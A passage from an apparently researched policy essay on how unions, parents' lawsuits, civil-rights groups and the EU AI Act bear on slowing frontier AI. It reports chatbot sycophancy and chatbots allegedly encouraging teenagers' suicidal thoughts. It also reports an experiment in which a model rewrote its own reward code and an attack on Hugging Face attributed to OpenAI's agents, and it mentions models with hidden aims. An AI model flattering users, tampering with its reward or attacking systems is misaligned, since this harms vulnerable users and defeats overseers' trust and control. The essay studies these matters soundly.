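Such a law still lets an employer use an AI system's assessment as evidence, and its effect depends on the manager who makes the final decision. A manager with hundreds of cases and little time may approve whatever the system recommends, and one who overrules it may have to explain why. AI companies have a similar problem when they ask staff to supervise agents that work faster than people can read. Research on making human review effective could help in both settings, but California's law applies to how employers treat their staff and wouldn't require an AI company to review what its agents do.

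### A teachers' leader calls for a pause

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), has gone much further than the AFL-CIO, to which her union belongs. In her September 2026 AFT column, *AI safety must be the priority*, she called on officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings about rogue agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction".

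On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until enforceable safeguards were in place and independent experts had verified them. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that the next day Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in a Senate speech.

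Weingarten's demand covers development, so it would apply inside a laboratory before any release. It doesn't specify how to identify a dangerous system or who would verify the safeguards. The MIRI draft treaty proposes compute thresholds and inspections for these purposes.

Weingarten's demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement is evidence against Shulman's prediction that other movements would seek remedies only for their own complaints. It fits another part of his argument, that evidence of danger would move people more than worries about privacy could. She relies on warnings from researchers and from people inside the companies, and nothing that has happened in a classroom would lead anyone to demand such a ban.

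Her union also had some reason to stay quiet, since it has received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that leaders of other unions who embrace AI face opposition from some ordinary members.

A union gives up less by making a public statement than by making a demand it has to trade something for. The AFT already expects AI companies that want a place in classrooms to accept independently certified rules on student data, safety and accountability, so it could test its commitment to a pause on frontier training by also refusing to work with any company that broke one. It would then give up money and influence for a measure that has little to do with teaching conditions.

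### Data workers

Companies need people to label examples, rate models' answers and identify material that a model should not produce. Many of these people work for contractors in poorer countries. They want higher pay, treatment for psychological harm, recognition of their unions, and credit for their part in building AI.

The best-known case is in Kenya, where OpenAI hired an outsourcing company, Sama, in late 2021 to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to detect such text. An investigation by *Time* magazine in January 2023 found that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said the number was 70. Four workers told the magazine that the job had left them mentally scarred and that the counselling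 was inadequate. Sama said that counselling was available at any time. It ended the work eight months early.

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. A union has difficulty winning recognition from a developer when a contractor employs the workers, because each company can say the other is responsible for pay and care.

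These workers' complaints matter for alignment because developers rely on human judgements to teach models what to do and to train the filters that check them. A tired worker with two minutes to read a disturbing passage will make more mistakes. Better pay and longer breaks might therefore improve the data, although the *Time* investigation did not test this.

Better pay for data workers would hardly slow scaling. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total. At ten times the price, they would have cost about $2 million, a fifth of the $10 million Shulman used as an example of a small budget for chips. Developers now buy much more data work, including from doctors and programmers, but their other spending has grown too. A developer could also give the work to a contractor in another country or train a model to label the data.

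### Building unions and data centres

The building trades unions have the strongest interest in more AI construction. Officials quoted in AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) estimate that data centres account for at least 40 percent of members' working hours at one group of unions in central Ohio, and at least half at an electricians' branch around Washington. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200 apprentices after recruiting none for four years.

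In September 2026 several of these unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data centre operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to help write state and local standards in 2027 and hopes to prevent moratoriums in return. It plans to begin in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Its members include the electricians' union, whose president said blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs".

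Building unions have also fought measures much milder than a ban, although the alliance presents itself as a supporter of sensible rules. According to AP, they opposed an Illinois proposal to require data centres to supply their own energy, and resisted attempts to end a tax exemption in Virginia. A Pennsylvania state senator complained that union-backed legislation was weaker than hers and was drawing support away from it.

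Other workers have reasons to oppose these campaigns. An electrician may get several years of work from a data centre that later runs software to replace an accountant. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides.

The AFL-CIO debated the split at its 2026 convention. In an interview with Mueller, *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Shuler said the result was that unions would support data centres that pay their share of costs, use water and electricity carefully, provide union jobs and have the community's support. She confirmed that this ruled out supporting a moratorium. The compromise keeps the federation together, but its conditions don't protect members who fear losing office jobs to AI.

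The same Jacobin article suggests that public opposition gives building unions a chance to demand more from AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, doubts that they have this much power. He told AP that if his union supported a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built".

The evidence on his point is mixed. His union's internal survey found members on more than 90 percent of American data centre projects. A contractors' association suggested that about one-third of the labour on these projects is probably unionised, as in other commercial construction. Both figures can be correct because the survey counted every site that employs any of his members. Companies could hire non-union workers instead, but replacing skilled pipefitters on most sites at once would take time. Labour agreements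 for large projects usually forbid strikes, so a union that wanted safety conditions would have to demand them before signing.

### Employees of the AI companies

Employees of the AI companies are the hardest group to classify. On 29 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, senior staff at the largest AI and technology companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. They acted collectively as workers but asked for nothing about their own pay or jobs. Their demand is close to Amodei's later case for pacing, and their main concern places them in the AI safety movement.

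Earlier protests in the technology industry usually targeted a particular contract. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. In 2019 Microsoft staff objected to a contract to supply headsets to the US Army, but the company refused to cancel it. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

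The Maven protesters had an easier task than the 2026 signatories because Google could give up one contract and keep nearly all its business. A frontier developer that slows down alone risks losing its position to competitors, which helps explain why the signatories appealed to the government. Appealing to the government also made their letter less threatening to their employers, who could agree with it and keep training models until a law applied to everyone.

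Employees can put pressure on a company by resigning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he also asked other researchers to consider what they were helping to create. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Four days later Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) links their statements to the public attention that followed Coxon's resignation, but the Hugging Face attack had already put both companies under pressure.

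OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much power they have when they act together. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Many of them owned shares that were about to become much more valuable, so their demand also served their financial interest. A strike for slower development would put the same kind of wealth at risk.

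AI researchers' bargaining power may also shrink. Companies compete for researchers because few people can do the work, but the companies are trying to automate it. If they succeed, a walkout would stop less of the work. Researchers would then be in the same position as the writers and drivers whose jobs their models threaten, and would have more reason to want a union.

### What bargaining can reach

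The table applies the five questions to the main demands of each group.

| Question | Workers facing replacement or monitoring | Data workers | Building unions | AI company employees' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What harm does it target? | Job losses, surveillance and unfair decisions | Low pay and psychological harm | Loss of construction work | AI advancing faster than safety measures |
| At what stage does it act? | Use at work | Preparation of training data | Construction | Development |
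| What does it limit? | What employers may do with AI | Pay and conditions for data work | Very little, since they want more construction | The pace of development |
| What would satisfy its backers? | Contracts and laws that give workers a say | Fair pay, medical care and recognition | Union jobs on well-run sites | Safety measures that have caught up |
| Does it hold if the developer moves? | Yes, because it binds the employer | No, because contractors can hire elsewhere | No, because the jobs move too | Only if foreign developers also slow down |

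A developer's relocation weakens rules on workplace AI less than it weakens most outside demands, because the rules bind employers. An employer in California has to obey the state's law wherever its software comes from. But this also leaves the developer free to train any model it likes, as long as the customer uses it lawfully.

Most AI laboratories have no union, and bargaining might reach further if they did. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were trying to join one, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. In the United States, employers must bargain with unions over wages, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that they need not bargain over closing part of a business for purely economic reasons, although they must bargain over the effects on staff. A company probably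 wouldn't have to bargain over a decision to train a larger model either.

Automated AI research is a more promising subject for bargaining. In 1964 the court held that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor. A union of AI researchers could argue that handing their work to a model is similar. Even if the union won, the company could still automate the work if it negotiated in good faith and the two sides failed to agree. The union would gain notice and some delay, and perhaps a contract that kept people in charge of research. Keeping people in charge would be one of the few workplace demands to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

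### Slower adoption and the money for scaling

Workplace restrictions could still slow AI development indirectly. If employers buy less AI, developers earn less and may have less to spend on chips and training. There is no good direct evidence of how large this effect would be.

A rough model by the author suggests that union contracts alone would do little to slow an AI developer's growth. The assumptions are that unionised and non-unionised workers use AI equally, that contracts prevent half of the use in unionised workplaces, and that all of the developer's revenue comes from American employers. With one worker in ten in a union, the developer would lose 5 percent of its revenue. If its revenue doubles every year, it would make up the loss in about 27 days. A complete ban in unionised workplaces would set it back about eight weeks, and a national law that halved AI use in every workplace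 would set it back a year.

These figures probably overstate the effect of union contracts, because AI developers also earn money from consumers and foreign customers, and programmers, who use AI heavily, seldom belong to unions. The model also assumes that spending on scaling rises and falls with revenue, but investors pay for much of it, and Google and Meta can draw on their advertising businesses.

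Investors care about future sales, so a national restriction could reduce funding by more than the first year's lost revenue. A few Hollywood contracts are unlikely to change investors' expectations. Weak demand might even help frontier development for a while, because a company with fewer customers could use its idle chips for training or for its own research agents.

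## Protecting children and holding companies liable for their products

Workplace rules mostly apply to employers, but parents are leading a campaign to hold AI developers responsible for how their chatbots interact with children and other vulnerable people.

Some of these parents lost a child to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Their lawyers come mainly from the Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the firm Edelson. Child-safety groups such as Fairplay and Common Sense Media press for regulation. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also told the main AI companies to do more about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

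Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight complaints share large identical passages and often resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta over social media. Meta had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, so OpenAI has reason to take the new suits seriously.

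### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first prominent case in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after growing attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired them. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards, that the relationship with the chatbot caused her son to withdraw from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

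In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. That distinction helps later plaintiffs, because American courts seldom hold anyone liable for spreading ideas.

No court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reported that the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes the five settlements as preliminary, and F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German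 report citing Reuters, says the families had not been paid. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal, computing and staff costs.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Hendrix (2025) summarises their claims in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The parents say that ChatGPT, then running on the GPT-4o model, made Adam psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. They accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. OpenAI denies causing Adam's death and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

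In February 2026 a California court grouped Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the cases, and only two of those involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The coordinated cases were still pending in late October.

### What the campaign asks for

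The campaign's demands range from keeping children off a product to making its developer pay for injuries. An age limit bars people below a stated age and requires the company to check users' ages. A narrower ban on companion features for minors would still let a child get help with homework, but not use a chatbot that simulates friendship, romance or therapy. A crisis protocol sets a procedure for conversations about suicide or self-harm, such as giving the user a helpline number or alerting a parent. A duty of care in design requires the company to look for foreseeable harms while building the product and to take reasonable steps against them, for example by leaving out features that prolong conversations.

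Product liability makes a company pay when a defective product injures someone, even if the company was careful. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains is one of the standard tests for a defect.

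California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is AI, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

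Unlike SB 243, the GUARD Act would require age checks and ban companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in October 2025. Adults too would have to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. As introduced, the bill would also require chatbots to disclose at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes that they are not human. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

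The campaign has already changed products. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations in late 2025. OpenAI added parental controls, withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026 and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

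### Sycophancy

Many of the lawsuits blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users against their interests. Sycophancy is a failure of alignment in a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and it comes from training. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train software to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. The model learns to agree with users because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

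Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that all of them were sycophantic. Both human judges and software trained on human preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Trial users had liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

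Some evidence suggests that sycophancy can lead to worse behaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, beginning with flattery of users' political views. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although they had never trained it to do so. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The rate was very low and the tasks were artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how often deployed models would do this.

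Parents and alignment advocates both want developers to fix sycophancy, but a company could meet most of the legal demands without fixing it. An age limit keeps children away from the model without changing it. A crisis protocol can interrupt a conversation about suicide while the model continues to flatter adults. If AI systems do much of the alignment research, as Carlsmith expects, a sycophantic system might tell researchers that a flawed safety method works.

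### Internal documents as evidence

In discovery, each side of a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to release the model ahead of a Google product. Discovery could show what the tests found and who decided to go ahead, which alignment advocates also want to know. Courts can order a company to hand over records quickly. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI a few days to produce an alleged stalker's chat logs and ordered it to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

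However, a settlement usually ends discovery, and courts often let companies keep the evidence they hand over confidential. If a family accepts a fair offer, the public may therefore learn nothing more about how the company tested its model.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to publish less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes how a family suing OpenAI cites the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models' behavior. The rulebook forbids reproducing copyrighted text even if a user asks, but its guidance on medical advice carries less authority. The family argues that OpenAI could have set an equally firm limit on advice about medication. The argument is reasonable, but a company that had published no rulebook would not have faced it. Mandatory disclosure would reduce this problem, because companies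 could no longer protect themselves by publishing nothing.

### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

Ellen hoped that the creatives' lawsuits would become a template for suits over unsafe products. Product liability would be a good remedy for catastrophic AI if three premises held:

1. A court can identify an injury and trace it to the company.
2. The company can afford the damages.
3. The harm happens after the product has reached someone.

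Causation is hard to prove even when a chatbot has talked to only one person. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports on a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. A federal judge let separate suits over the two deaths continue, partly because ChatGPT might have caused one death and not the other. A dangerous model that is still in training may not have injured anyone. If a company used a model with hidden aims to build its successor, nobody outside the company would have a claim for damages or even know the model existed.

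The Hugging Face incident did have an identifiable victim, and investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. But product liability assumes that a product has reached someone, and OpenAI had not sold or released the agents. Hugging Face could still have sued for negligence, which requires no sale. Damages, however, depend on the harm done, which was small, and not on the much greater harm that Amodei feared from a stronger swarm.

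Damages from a catastrophe would also be more than any developer could pay. Character Technologies, with estimated liabilities of $50 million to $100 million, could not survive its existing costs. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American agencies use when they assess safety rules, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, about 550 times the Meta settlement. A company can lose only what it owns, and nobody could sue it after human extinction, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster far larger than one that would bankrupt it.

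### Making companies pay for risk in advance

Defenders of liability reply that it works mainly by changing what companies do before harm occurs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. A company would then be liable for resulting harm even if it had been careful. The rule would also cover internal testing, because liability wouldn't depend on the company having sold anything.

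Weil would also use punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, to charge companies for catastrophes that nobody could collect on. When an AI system caused a smaller accident that pointed to a risk of catastrophe, a court would add an amount for that risk. In a simple version,

punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. Because the company would pay only if the smaller accident happened, the court would have to add $1 billion to the $10 million award. A company that expected such a ruling would have reason to spend up to about $100 million to remove the risk.

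The formula depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's losses would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 100 times the losses. The method also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

Insurance avoids some of these problems. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. If developers needed the policy before training a system, an insurer would have to judge the risk first and could demand tests or refuse cover. If every insurer refused, the requirement would halt the project. But insurers usually price risks from past claims, and there are none for an AI takeover. A government would also have to decide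 how dangerous each kind of system is in order to set the amount of cover.

### Florida's request to control development

Courts can also issue injunctions, orders to do or stop doing something, before anyone has won damages. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wanted OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop prolonging conversations, and stop misrepresenting the product's safety. He also wanted to bar the company from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval.

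Uthmeier relied on the Hugging Face incident and on OpenAI leaders' own calls for restraint. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his argument that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI responded by citing its September pause and calling for industry-wide rules. The court had apparently not ruled by late October. OpenAI is based in California, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* doubts that an order would have force outside Florida.

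Arkansas made a similar demand in October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that only Arkansas sought to restrict advanced AI testing and self-improving models until OpenAI had additional safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* attributes the demand on self-improvement to the states in general. Either way, officials who sued over harm to children have asked for limits on AI development itself, which Shulman did not expect from such campaigns. Like Weingarten, they cite warnings and incidents from inside the AI companies among their reasons.

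### Would a safe children's product be enough?

The table applies the five questions to the campaign's main demands.

| Question | Child-safety rules | Product liability | Florida's injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm does it target? | Harm to children from chatbots | Injuries from defective products | Harm to children and the public, including from runaway AI |
| At what stage does it act? | Design, release and use | After an injury, though the threat affects design | Development, release and use |
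| What does it limit? | Children's access and some features | Nothing directly, but it makes unsafe products expensive | New models without outside approval, and several features of ChatGPT |
| What would satisfy its backers? | A safe product for children, or one for adults only | Compensation and safer design | Independent safeguards and approval |
| Does it hold if the developer moves? | Yes, for products offered where the rules apply | Mostly, if courts can reach the company | Doubtful, even within the United States |

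A developer could satisfy much of the campaign by making a product that is safe for children, and still train larger models. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, want restrictions on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his father said that AI would help cure cancer and asked why it needed to engage with children at all.

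The attorneys general may be harder to satisfy. OpenAI could offer them a settlement like Meta's, with money and strong protections for children but no outside approval of new models. Most states might accept, as most did with Meta. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida was one of two states that refused the Meta deal. Florida is therefore the state most likely to show whether this campaign would hold out for control over development.

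## Banning harmful uses and breaking up concentrated power

Most of the families suing chatbot makers went to court after someone had been hurt, but civil-rights, digital-rights, anti-war and anti-monopoly groups want rules that apply before anyone is harmed. Some want governments to ban particular uses of AI, such as face recognition in public places and autonomous weapons, and to require audits of the uses that remain legal. Others want to change who controls the technology by breaking up large companies, putting AI under public control or giving more people access to models.

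### Uses that campaigners want banned

Opponents of face recognition make two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that the software makes mistakes. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he didn't commit, after software matched his driving licence photo to security camera footage of a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone. The second complaint is that software that works well would let the police identify everyone at a protest. Greater accuracy makes that problem worse, so opponents of mass surveillance want a ban. In 2019 San Francisco banned its agencies, including the police, from using face recognition.

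Automated decisions about benefits can do great harm with very simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, divided people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and used the result to demand repayments from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. This calculation needs no AI model, which supports Shulman's premise that limiting the size of models does not address such complaints.

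Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposes that governments ban practices including face recognition in public spaces, predictive policing (forecasting crime from past data), software that infers people's emotions, and fully automated hiring and firing. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's report on the industry, proposes further bans, such as bans on using AI to deny health insurance claims or using surveillance data to set prices and wages.

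Both documents favour "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice outright. An official can enforce such a rule without judging how well the software works or whether the company took enough care. But a company can sometimes avoid the rule by changing the practice just enough to fall outside its wording.

### Audits and who controls them

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly audits that check certain automated hiring tools for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that strongly influence hiring decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies.

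AI companies have similar discretion. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model without the usual report on safety tests, on the grounds that the model "isn't at the frontier". AI Now also criticises the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. A year later, the companies could list the tests they had run but could not show that any of those tests had reduced risk.

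AI Now therefore wants independent testing throughout development and use, and enforcement agencies with their own technical staff. It would keep foundation models, the general models on which other products are built, out of nuclear plants and other safety-critical settings until they pass the tests engineers apply to other systems there. Accountable Tech would make companies prove their products are not harmful, and compares this with medicine, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are approved.

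These demands are close to the safety cases and outside testing that alignment advocates want. Testing throughout development could also cover a model before its release, which most of the campaigns' other demands would not. But a civil-rights auditor compares how a system treats different groups of people, while an alignment auditor checks whether a model deceives its testers or tries to escape its sandbox. One law could give both auditors the access they need if it required both kinds of test.

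### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, days before the White House published its AI plan, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute published the launch statement, which calls for AI policy that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". It says workers, teachers, parents and affected communities should decide how AI is introduced, and may decide some systems should never be used. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* later gave the membership as more than 130.

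The members include groups from nearly every campaign described so far: the American Federation of Teachers, the eastern branch of the Writers Guild, Friends of the Earth, Memphis Community Against Pollution, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents bereaved parents. None of the groups on the launch list is mainly concerned with loss of control.

Under the advocacy coalition framework, the plan brings the outside campaigns closer to a single coalition than anything else they have done. Its members share a policy core belief that the power of the largest technology companies causes the problem, but they do not share a programme. The launch statement leaves concrete policies to the member organisations, and some of these policies conflict. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana group, wants a moratorium on the largest data centres. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group,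 wants more companies to have access to computing power, which a moratorium would make harder to provide.

### Changing who controls AI

Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in data centres. All three also develop AI models or own shares in companies that do. Accountable Tech argues that this double role drives a "toxic arms race" in which each company rushes unsafe products to market. It would ban dominant cloud companies from owning any part of a large commercial AI business. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft its shares in OpenAI.

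Other proposals would help new companies compete. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* calls for regulators to block mergers, end exclusive partnerships and make dominant companies offer computing power to all customers on fair terms. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed a "public option", in which the government would own computing power and offer it alongside private suppliers.

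The anti-monopoly groups have won little so far. AI Now complains that competition authorities have opened many inquiries into AI partnerships but seldom acted on them. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020. It later proposed restricting the company's AI investments, then softened the proposal, and in September 2025 the judge refused to break up the company.

### How the EU AI Act combines the two agendas

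The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Different groups campaigned for each part, though some wanted both.

Digital-rights groups did the most to bring about the bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits organisations such as Access Now and EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, with an important role, and notes that the final law prohibits more than the European Commission first proposed. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* attributes the Parliament's vote for broad limits on biometric surveillance to years of work by 80 groups in the Reclaim Your Face campaign.

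According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the law forbids social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most live face recognition by police in public places. Campaigners had asked for broader bans. The Parliament had supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but Biometric Update reported that the final agreement with national governments departed from it. In Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, a critic of the law in the Parliament said that police could still use face recognition on recorded video without a court's approval. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* calls the bans "full of holes". Amnesty International also criticized the law in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

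The rules on general models had broader support. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the Commission's first draft effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. In April 2023 researchers from AI Now, Mozilla and other organisations published a brief against the exemption, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. Timnit Gebru, the researcher Shulman had quoted as treating talk of an AGI apocalypse as a distraction, helped lead the effort.

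The AI safety movement wanted the same thing. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023) asked lawmakers to hold the developers of general models responsible and to create a European AI Office. When Germany, France and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that November, the institute warned in *Protect the EU AI Act* that "controls begin upstream, not downstream". The campaign group ControlAI also fought the exemption and counts the exemption's defeat as an achievement. With so many groups involved, nobody can say how much each contributed.

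This tests Shulman's view better than quotations from individual critics do. People who dismissed fears of an AI takeover did press for rules on developers as well as on uses, because they thought a company building on someone else's model could not fix faults it could not see. But they asked for scrutiny and responsibility, which is consistent with Shulman's prediction only that such groups would not fight for a limit on size.

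### The compute threshold

The Act singles out models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a general model has the capabilities of such a model if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls this an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, since a fixed number would gradually stop identifying the right models.

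A developer that crosses the EU threshold can still train the model but must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The MIRI draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of that level. A data centre just under the 25 MW limit common in American ballot measures could reach the EU threshold in about 13 days, on the same assumptions as before.

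The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to assess its risks during training, but one that keeps a model for its own research outside Europe probably has no obligations under the Act.

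### Enforcement in Europe

The parts of the Act are taking effect at different times.

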